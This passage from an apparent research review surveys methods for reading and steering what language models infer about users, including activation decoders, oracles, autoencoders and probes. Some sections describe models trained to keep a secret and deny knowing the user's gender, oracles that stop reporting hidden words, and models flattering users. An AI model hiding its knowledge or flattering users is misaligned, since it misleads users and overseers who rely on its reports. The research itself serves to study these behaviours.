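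The edits may have failed to control the subject model partly because later tokens draw on the user's message at every layer, so the original trait survives in the unedited layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because another decoder that read the inputs to attention at every layer was equally good at reading but also failed at control. Some of the edits probably changed the decoder's output without changing what the subject model uses. If a designer let users correct a trait through such a decoder, the correction might update the display without changing the model's answers.

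Choi and colleagues also traced which neurons influenced the model's belief about a user's country and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened the neurons for France, the model became more likely to name France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers changed to match, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. The single-layer decoder did as well as the other on this test. Evidently it can track a real change in the model's belief, even though an artificial change can make it answer wrongly.

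### Later decoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept LatentQA's basic design but aimed for a decoder that could answer almost any question. They trained it on about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions about system prompts from the LatentQA data, 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true, and in the other 600,000 the decoder has to give the words just before or after the saved activations. This last kind needs no labels, so more examples can be made from any text.

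They also changed how the activations enter the decoder. If v is a vector from the subject model and h is the decoder's own vector at a placeholder position, the new vector is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

This adds v, rescaled to the length of h. Replacing h with v, as in LatentQA, had made the vectors at these positions grow up to 100,000 times longer during training.

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the model's internals. Its training data included no activations from models trained to keep a secret. Most of its answers were still wrong, though, and they were as fluent as the correct ones.

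*Predictive Concept Decoders*, by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), puts a list of concepts between the activations and the decoder. An encoder compares the activation vector at each token with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 that match most strongly. The decoder receives only these, so a person can inspect everything an answer could have come from. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to it.

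Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The encoder read activations from 16 consecutive tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the encoder's concepts. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys, leaving out gender and age. When the first stage had used enough text, the decoder matched a LatentQA decoder that saw the full activations on those two traits.

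The list can help check a surprising answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. This would be stronger evidence if the same concept were rarely active for harmless requests, but its label mentions full stops first, so it may be active for many kinds of text. Other labels are hard to relate to the answer. In one example where the model took the user to be a man, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

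Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject model together. The verbalizer takes in one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and is trained to reproduce the vector. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward, so nobody has to supply a correct description of any activation. Both models are first trained on Claude-written summaries of text, because without this stage the descriptions were nonsense.

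The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The practice stage reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the full training 0.6 to 0.8, so the remaining squared error was 20% to 40% of what the average would give.

One of their cases concerns a user model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five conversations with similar switches, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language that the model would switch to and hardly ever other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found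 prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an unprompted description is better evidence here than an answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question would suggest an answer. However, the method takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is better suited to investigating a strange conversation than to a live display.

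### Whether the answer comes from the activations

A decoder could give the right answer without reading the subject model's beliefs. It could reconstruct the conversation from the activations and reason from that, or rely on its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of both.

In one of the original LatentQA tests, the decoder had to state facts such as a country's currency, given activations from a phrase that named the country. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the phrase itself instead of the activations. On Llama, the decoder and the copy both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact. On another model, Ministral, the copy scored 0.68 and the decoder 0.61. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and answers based on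 the reconstructed text were about as good as the decoder's for most of the six kinds of fact. Success on this test therefore shows only that the activations contain the text.

To separate what the decoder had learned from what the subject model had learned, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and countries, and trained only the subject model on their biographies. When the countries fitted the names, the decoder got 72% of them right. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted them, it got 3%. When the people and facts were both made up, it got none. The researchers then trained only the decoder on made-up facts. Its answers matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, although the subject model had not been trained on the people involved. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, so some of these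 answers may have matched by chance.

The objection is particularly serious for user models. Transluce's decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, so it probably shares the same stereotypes. If it recovers a mention of the Eiffel Tower, it may infer that the user is French just as the subject model did, and so match the revealed belief without decoding it. The 73% agreement doesn't rule this out. A fair baseline would be a third copy of the model, trained on the same examples but given only the conversation. The experiment with neurons is better evidence, because the decoder's answer changed while the user's words stayed the same.

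Karvonen and colleagues repeated the invented-people test on their oracles. With shuffled facts, accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained models to about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These figures are low, but the facts were not in the text, and the oracle hadn't learned them in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes better conversational data and activations from several layers at once.

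### Models that keep a known secret

A cleaner test needs a belief about the user that the researchers know and the conversation doesn't reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created such a belief by training two versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer questions about health, lifestyle and similar subjects, one as if the user were a woman and the other as if the user were a man. They also trained both versions to deny knowing the user's gender. To confirm that the models had learned it, they asked questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had the user's gender in its prompt.

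Activation oracles do very well on these models, but their accuracy can depend on how they are trained. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle only on questions about system prompts, it got the user's gender right 91% of the time at the best learning rate and 65% at the next best, where chance is 50%. Training on the full mixture gave steadier results. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because each model holds the same belief about every user, whereas a chatbot has to form a new one in each conversation.

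Another way to exclude the text is to run the original model and the trained model on the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference reflects the training rather than the words of the prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described such differences in words and recovered the secret word for most of the models tested.

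Secret-keeping models have also revealed a failure that readers wouldn't notice from a decoder's fluent answers. For *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf". Training an oracle on a model hiding a word could make it worse at naming that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for those trained on models hiding the same word. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but didn't report it.

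The effect concerns secret words, and it was much weaker for models trained to refuse outright. But a belief that a chatbot holds about nearly everyone, such as Llama's default that users live in the United States, would be just as constant in a decoder's training data. Researchers could plant such a belief in a chatbot and check whether a decoder trained on that chatbot still reports it.

### What a reconstruction score can show

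A high reconstruction score is evidence that an autoencoder's description carries information from the activation, but the description can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

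Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French barely lowered the reconstruction score, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Many of the details are still false. For a text on Korean history, for example, a description may name a chronicle the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

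On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the researchers consider this a weak test of any single claim. They trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens more than claims that appear once. This evidence comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for claims about what the model believes.

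*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, and a display would also need this. "The user is a Russian nurse" contains two claims, and the description could score well overall even if one of them is invented.

### Confidence

A decoder that is often wrong could still be useful if it gave a reliable sign of when to trust it. Its confidence should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles are not trained to express uncertainty and often guess. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to add a confidence score to four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination.

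The simplest method, asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, was useless on all four. On the largest Qwen model, the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of examples, the oracle gave 100% for both the correct word and a wrong one.

Asking the same question 20 times with some randomness worked much better. The confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, so 15 out of 20 gives 75%. In the same pair of examples, this method assigned 75% confidence to the correct answer and 10% to the wrong one. It was the best-calibrated method when the oracle had to give free-form answers. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the amount of randomness.

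When the researchers knew the 20 possible words, they got the best results by computing the oracle's probability for each word and choosing the most probable one. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method, and it more than doubled the accuracy on some oracles. When the oracle answered freely, generic words such as "secret" took probability away from the right word.

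A display could use the same approach for traits with a short list of values, such as age group. Choi and colleagues already do something similar when they average the decoder's probabilities over reordered options. But scores that are well calibrated on secret words may not be well calibrated on these traits, so the designer would have to check them against revealed beliefs, which are hard to measure in real conversations.

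## Changing the user model to test whether it drives the answers

A readout can correctly identify what the activations contain without explaining the model's answer. Every attention step and MLP multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices, which respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A probe has its own weights, fitted to labels, so it can detect a direction that no later layer uses. Such a representation has no effect on the answer, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls it epiphenomenal.

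Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. Researchers choose a vector v̂ of length 1 that is supposed to stand for a trait, such as "female", and at certain layers they replace the activation vector x with

x′ = x + N·v̂,

where N is the size of the push. The user's words stay the same. If the answers change in the way one would expect for that trait, the direction can affect them. If they don't change, the direction may be idle, but the push may also have been too small or at the wrong layer, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

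### The first steering tests on a user model

Chen and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-Chat-13B. For each of their four traits, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its user model pushed towards a different value each time: adolescent or older adult, male or female, some schooling or college, low or high socioeconomic status. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

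The researchers used N = 8 at layers 20 to 29, settings they had picked by trying a few other questions, and applied the push until the answer was complete. They compared two sets of vectors. One came from the weights of the reading probes, which used the appended sentence about the user's trait. The other came from what they call control probes, which used the same conversations and labels but took activations from the last token of the user's own message, with nothing appended.

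| Trait | Steering success, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Reading accuracy, control probe | Reading accuracy, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly worse than the reading probes at reading each trait and better at changing it. With 30 questions per trait, the differences in changing traits are small, such as four questions for gender and one for socioeconomic status, but they all favor the control probes. In total, the control probes succeeded on 117 of 120 questions and the reading probes on 105.

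Some of the changes affected factual claims as well as style. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its user model was pushed towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A tight budget doesn't change which flights exist, though it might be a reason to recommend a connecting one. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

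### Why the best reader was not the best lever

Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on the chatbot's internal activity just before it carried out many different requests. The reading probes were trained on its activity just before it named a trait of the user, so the direction they found may partly represent "the next word is 'female'". That is of little use for changing the answer to a question about hair.

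The best classifier can also steer the model poorly for a more general, geometric reason. Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, and that on average the first differs by 2 between female and male users and the second by 0.5, so the difference between the group averages is Δμ = (2, 0.5). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives the weights (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2). The second number gets more weight because it varies less. A push along these weights would mostly change the second number, although the two groups differ mostly in the first. If later layers respond to the first number, the push would be a poor way to change the model's answers.

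Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ contains the variances and covariances within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the classifier, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They scaled each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, which kept any direction from winning simply by pushing harder. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering favoured directions nearer to Δμ than reading did. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so nobody can assume the same ratio for users' traits, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on the concept.

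The size of the gap varies widely. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the best directions for detecting and for changing a property are close to 0° apart for the format of an answer and about 83° apart for hallucination. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), probes that were fairly good at detecting which values a text emphasised were almost at right angles to the directions that changed this emphasis.

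The best layer for reading can also differ from the best layer for steering. In one model studied in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), probes were most accurate at layer 27 and steering was most effective at layer 20. Across three models, the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to the end. The layers Chen and colleagues changed, 20 to 29 out of 40, fall within the range for steering, although their probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers. A display that lets users correct a trait may therefore need different directions for showing it and changing it.

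### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues looked for a single representation that would serve both purposes. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, whose weights stay fixed during training.

The teacher reads a conversation. The student receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, for instance about their level of education, and knows nothing of the conversation. The researchers take the teacher's activation vector h_T at the last token of the conversation, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, and multiply it by a matrix A to get a vector of just 128 numbers. A second matrix, B, expands this vector again and adds it to the student's activations:

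v = A h_T

h′_S = h_S + B v.

The student then answers the question. The target is b, the probabilities that the same model assigns to the options when it sees the conversation and the question together. If b̂ stands for the student's probabilities, training adjusts A and B to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b_k ln(b_k / b̂_k),

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose the model's belief is 80% "university" and 20% "school". A student that answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. At 75–25 the loss is below 0.01. Since the student has no other information about this particular user, anything that brings it closer to the model's belief must have come through the 128 numbers.

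The researchers applied this to 13 traits and about 58,000 texts, roughly half real conversations and half adversarial prompts. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered Llama's beliefs with a macro F1 score of 0.67, almost as well as probes on the full activations, which scored 0.70. The baseline was a probe on random vectors, which scored 0.32, rather than the stricter text-only baseline.

To change the gender the model assigned to a user, for example, they averaged the 128-number vectors of users the model had classified as men, did the same for women, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through B. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations each, and counted how often the answers to the multiple-choice questions changed. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors and with differences between the full activations.

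| Model | 128-number vector | Full activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

On Qwen, pushing in a random direction changed more than a quarter of the answers, so a flip rate of 38% is much less impressive than it looks without this control. The matrix B also matters. On Llama, the trained matrix did better than a random one of the same shape on 85 of the 86 pairs, with everything else unchanged. Some traits were still hard to change, such as the user's continent, for which only 18% of answers flipped on Qwen.

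The comparison with the full activations somewhat favours B, because B was trained on exactly the kind of question that the flip rate measures. B could have a high flip rate and still have little effect on anything except answers to questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues give a few examples from free writing in which an edit changed the protagonist of a story or the film that the model recommended. They also found that changing the model's belief about a user's intentions changes how often it refuses harmful requests, which is better evidence that the vector affects ordinary behaviour.

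They used the same models to test probes trained on explicit cues, such as "I don't have much money" placed before an unrelated request. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on similar sentences but only 0.43 on the beliefs the model formed in natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 on those beliefs and 0.72 on the cues. One likely cause is that a model represents a stated income differently from one inferred from how a person writes. The cue-trained probes had also seen only 70 different requests, so narrow training text may explain part of the drop. Either way, near-perfect accuracy on stated traits doesn't mean that a display based on the probes will work.

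### Spill-over from one trait to others

When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama towards a new value of one trait, its answers about the other 12 traits also changed, 37% of the time on average. This is less than the 78% for the intended trait, but more than the 21% for the intended trait when steering with the full activations.

Some of this spill-over may be reasonable. A model that now represents the user as poor may also revise its estimate of the user's education, as it would if the user had mentioned being short of money. But spill-over can also occur because the directions that represent different concepts overlap, as they must when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out that a push along one direction then inevitably disturbs the others.

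In Holmov and colleagues' models, four seemingly distinct user traits had nearly the same direction: benign rather than adversarial intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and a conversational rather than hostile manner. Their average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. A control labelled "trusts AI" would therefore also make the user look more benevolent to the model.

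One could separate the two causes by telling the model in the prompt that the user has a low income and measuring how much its other beliefs change. If steering changes them more than the statement does, the extra change is a side effect of steering. In the Hawaii example, too, steering labelled "low socioeconomic status" may have changed more than the chatbot's estimate of the user's means.

### Pushes outside the natural range

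Even an intervention that changes only its target can mislead if it puts the network into a state that no conversation would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that all natural activations for some class of inputs lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper reports similar departures in real networks with three common methods of intervention, including one that adds the difference between two average activations.

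Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. It is a problem if it activates a normally dormant pathway, because that pathway may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher was hoping for. Grant and colleagues call such results "misleadingly confirmatory". Their examples are synthetic, so it is unknown how often this happens when researchers steer chatbots.

The vectors added to activations in this field can be large. On Llama, Holmov and colleagues tried strengths from 16% to 191% of the average length of an activation vector. To guard against outright damage, they rejected any strength at which more than 15% of the questions no longer got a usable answer. But a model can give usable answers even when its activations are unlike those it normally produces. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a better check. It measured how much activations at the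 same position normally differ from one another, and confirmed that the altered activations stayed within about that range.

Successful steering therefore proves that a direction can change the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the direction does so when nobody intervenes. The chatbot that said there were no direct flights had been steered at ten consecutive layers. Testing whether it would say the same to someone who merely seemed poor would require giving it a conversation with such a person without changing its activations.

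### Removing a signal that is already there

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, started from the signal that a conversation itself produces. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same subjects. In one conversation of each pair, the user hinted at a race, gender or age without stating it, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa, while in the other, neutral remarks replaced the hints. Both ended with a request for five films.

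For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations of the neutral conversation from those of the other. Where the hints clearly affected the recommendations, larger differences in activations went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was white had no significant effect on the films in any of the five models, and the correlations for those hints were weak. This pattern is consistent with the signal affecting recommendations in normal use, but a correlation can't establish that it does.

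They then averaged the differences for each trait into a direction v̂ and took it out of the activations while the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v̂·h)v̂.

With α = 1, this deletes the component of h along v̂ exactly. If the films become less stereotyped, the model was relying on something in that direction. For a display, this test is more relevant than whether pushing h along v̂ can make the films more stereotyped.

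The conversations in this test contained hints of two traits, so that the researchers could check whether removing one affected the other. In seven of 18 combinations of model and trait, removing the targeted trait made the films associated with it significantly rarer. In three of those seven, the share of films associated with the other trait didn't change. In the clearest case, on Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and left the share for race almost the same. On Qwen3-8B, removing race in conversations that also hinted at age lowered the shares for race and age by 13 and 10 points.

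These figures come from whichever strength worked best, and Yan and colleagues tried values of α up to 5. Above 1, the method reverses the signal instead of just removing it. At α = 5 the reversed component is four times as large as the original, so the objection to large pushes applies here too. But random directions of the same strength had almost no effect on race-related films, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation.

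The experiment also can't show that the signal is a belief about the user, because a mention of Kwanzaa is a topic as well as a hint about who the user is, and a film about Black history would suit either. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the two, and they don't claim that the model infers who the user is before it chooses the films. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results on topic give empirical grounds for this concern.

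### Tracing an inferred gender to single neurons

Another way to avoid unnatural pushes is to start from an answer and work backwards, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In one example, the user mentions regularly lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to "gender =", and the model continued with "Male".

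They estimated each neuron's contribution to this output by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and each additional unit would raise the score by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6. The estimate uses a simplified version of the network in which all effects are linear. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, then searched for ones whose contributions distinguished the examples by the gender involved.

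One neuron in layer 24 perfectly separated the "male" examples from all the others. It contributed about 5% of the output score in those examples and 1% elsewhere, and its automatically generated description mentions gender markers. Another neuron, in layer 18, separated the non-binary examples almost as well, while the best neuron for women was less reliable. So a small number of identifiable neurons help the model infer a user's gender from a stated hobby. Choi and colleagues similarly found that a few dozen neurons or fewer influence the model's inference about a user's country.

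The circuit is incomplete, though. The descriptions mostly concern gender words and grammar, and don't show how weightlifting led to "male". Some of the neurons, including one in the first layer, probably just respond to the word "gender", which the researchers had supplied. In a separate experiment on state capitals, the researchers steered neurons, and scaling a single one changed most of the answers from the capital to the state. But for gender, they list only the neurons' estimated contributions.

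Arora and colleagues call the dataset "relatively contrived" because it forces the model to state a gender. They also found that the model doesn't store its inferences about users at any fixed token, which makes them hard to locate. The model may make some of these inferences only when an answer requires them. If so, a display that reads one position after each message could show "unknown" for gender just before the chatbot writes an answer that assumes one.

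## What models infer about users beyond age and gender

Research on user models has focused on traits such as age and gender largely because existing datasets pair people's writing with these traits. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 essay, gives this reason for its own choice of traits. It found that GPT-3.5 correctly guessed the gender of dating profile writers 86% of the time, but it argues that their beliefs, personality and gullibility matter much more. These would also be more useful to show users, since someone who gets a comforting answer to a difficult question learns more from "assumes you want reassurance" than from "female, 34".

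Researchers have studied what else models infer about users by reading the inferences from activations, by asking the model for them, and by observing how its behaviour changes between users. The last two methods also work on closed models such as Claude and GPT. However, an inference that a model states when asked may not affect its other replies, and a change in behaviour doesn't show which internal state caused it.

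### What the user wants

A person who asks "Was I wrong to skip the wedding?" may want a verdict or comfort, and a chatbot has to assume one or the other. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that models too often assume the user wants comfort, and that this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

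The first method was to ask the model directly. In the open-ended version, a model reads a message and describes its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms. Across three collections of requests for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most frequent word pair, appearing in 12% to 16% of the models' descriptions. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share reached 28% and 27% on Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the most frequent phrases were mostly about creative writing.

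In the scored version, the model rates the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user seeks emotional support, wants information or is right. The largest models' scores agreed moderately well with human annotators' scores. However, scoring the user first could make the model's next reply more sycophantic, which is the behaviour the scores are meant to explain.

To look for the same assumptions in activations, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict the scores. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 64% of the variation on average and 91% for emotional support. But many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's scores from Llama's activations shows that the activations contain the information GPT-4o used to score the message, which is weaker than showing that Llama makes the same assumption.

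Steering along the probes' directions provides better evidence. The researchers had a language model rate the steered replies for three kinds of sycophancy: comforting the user, hedging, and accepting a doubtful premise. Steering towards "seeks validation", "seeks emotional support" and similar assumptions about the user increased comforting and hedging. Steering towards "wants information" or "wants practical help" reduced comforting and slightly reduced the acceptance of doubtful premises. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering towards "wants objectivity" increased hedging, perhaps because steering towards objectivity also steers the model away from opinions. If a display had a slider labelled "wants objectivity", users who turned it up might get vaguer answers.

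Steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself also worked, but it cut an automatic measure of reply quality by more than half, while steering along the assumption directions cut it by about 10% at most. The assumption directions had little effect on sycophancy about trivia or on false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues caution that these directions may correspond to correlated features of the language rather than a single internal assumption.

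A model can also assume that users want validation without giving it to them. *Social Priors* (2026) compares versions of a model with different expectations of people. The antisocial version was more likely to assume that a user wanted validation, and in one case said the user was using a task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Yet its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. Predicting flattery from a readout of "wants validation" therefore also requires knowing how the model treats people who want it.

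Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the assumption matches what people want from a chatbot. They asked one group what kind of support they would expect if they asked an AI a question. They asked another group what kind of support the asker was seeking, without mentioning AI. The table shows the share who chose objective information over reassurance or empathy.

| Questions | From an AI | From other people |
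|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts about who was in the wrong | 46% | 32% |
| Questions phrased to seek reassurance | 42% | 6% |

People expected objective answers from AI more often, but the models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 on these questions. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training on conversations between humans. The wording may explain part of the gap, because one group reported what they would expect and the other reported what someone else was seeking. More than half of the participants still expected reassurance or empathy from an AI, so a chatbot that always assumed users did not want validation would also be wrong about many of them.

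### Whether the user means harm, and how the user feels

Bing's "You have not been a good user" sounded as if the model had stored a judgment of the user. The closest thing researchers have read from activations is harmful intent. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests before the model had written anything, with an AUROC above 0.9, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time. But these probes may be detecting harmful requests rather than a judgment of the user, since a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whoever sends it.

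To separate the effect of the request from the effect of information about the user, one can keep the request the same and change that information. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) does this with Qwen3-8B. Harmful requests alone produced activations close to those for known malicious prompts, but adding stored memories about the user moved the activations towards those for benign prompts. This fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that changing how a model represents a user's intentions changes how often it refuses. But any additional text might shift the activations, so the comparison needs a control with unrelated text of the same length.

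Researchers have also read users' feelings from activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. For each party's turns, they derived separate directions for the human's emotion and the assistant's.

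The direction for a sad human during the human's turn was almost the same as the one for a sad assistant during the assistant's turn. Both were nearly at right angles to the directions for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers renamed the two parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to have one direction for "the present speaker is sad" and another for "the other speaker is sad", with none specifically for the user. The Othello network similarly represents "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A display of the user's mood would need one probe for the user's messages and another for the chatbot's replies. The second probe might partly measure the chatbot's reaction instead of the user's mood, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "other speaker" directions also seem to contain how the present speaker might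 react.

### What the user believes and knows

A chatbot explaining why honey keeps for years should answer differently if the user thinks honey goes bad. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), an informal study of Qwen3-8B, tests whether the model's activations encode what the user believes. It uses 121 facts that people often get wrong. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a statement, disbelieved it or were unsure. These users were supposed to imply their view without stating it. After three to six exchanges about something else, the user asked a neutral question about the original subject.

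At that point, a probe identified the user's view on facts outside its training data 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a word-count classifier. This gap of 24 percentage points is much larger than any Garg found for the original demographic probes. Right after the user's first message, the probe scored 93.1% and the word-count classifier 86.4%, so the later test is more informative.

Attempts to change the belief by steering failed. The direction from "disbelieves" to "believes" also differed greatly between facts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. The directions must have something in common, since the probe worked on new facts. Some of the difference may be noise, because each direction came from only a few conversations. So far, there is evidence that the model's activations represent the user's belief, but not that this representation affects its answers.

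*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) tests whether a model infers its conversation partner's expertise. Llama 3.3 70B played both sides of 28 conversations in which two people plan a study. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and could reveal this only through how they approached the problem. Just before the model wrote its next turn, a probe at layer 8 of 80 identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 32% from surface features of the text and 25% by chance. The 79% is probably too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and turn in a very small dataset.

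By layer 40, the probe's accuracy had fallen almost to chance. To find out where the information has an effect, Okamoto and Sarti took two conversations in which one participant's expertise differed, and added the difference between their activations to one of them at a single layer. They then measured how far a probe at the last layer moved:

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target).

If this probe gives "professor" a probability of 0.2 in the target conversation, 0.8 in the source conversation and 0.5 after the change, E is 0.5. The measured E was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model records expertise early and uses it only in the second half of the network.

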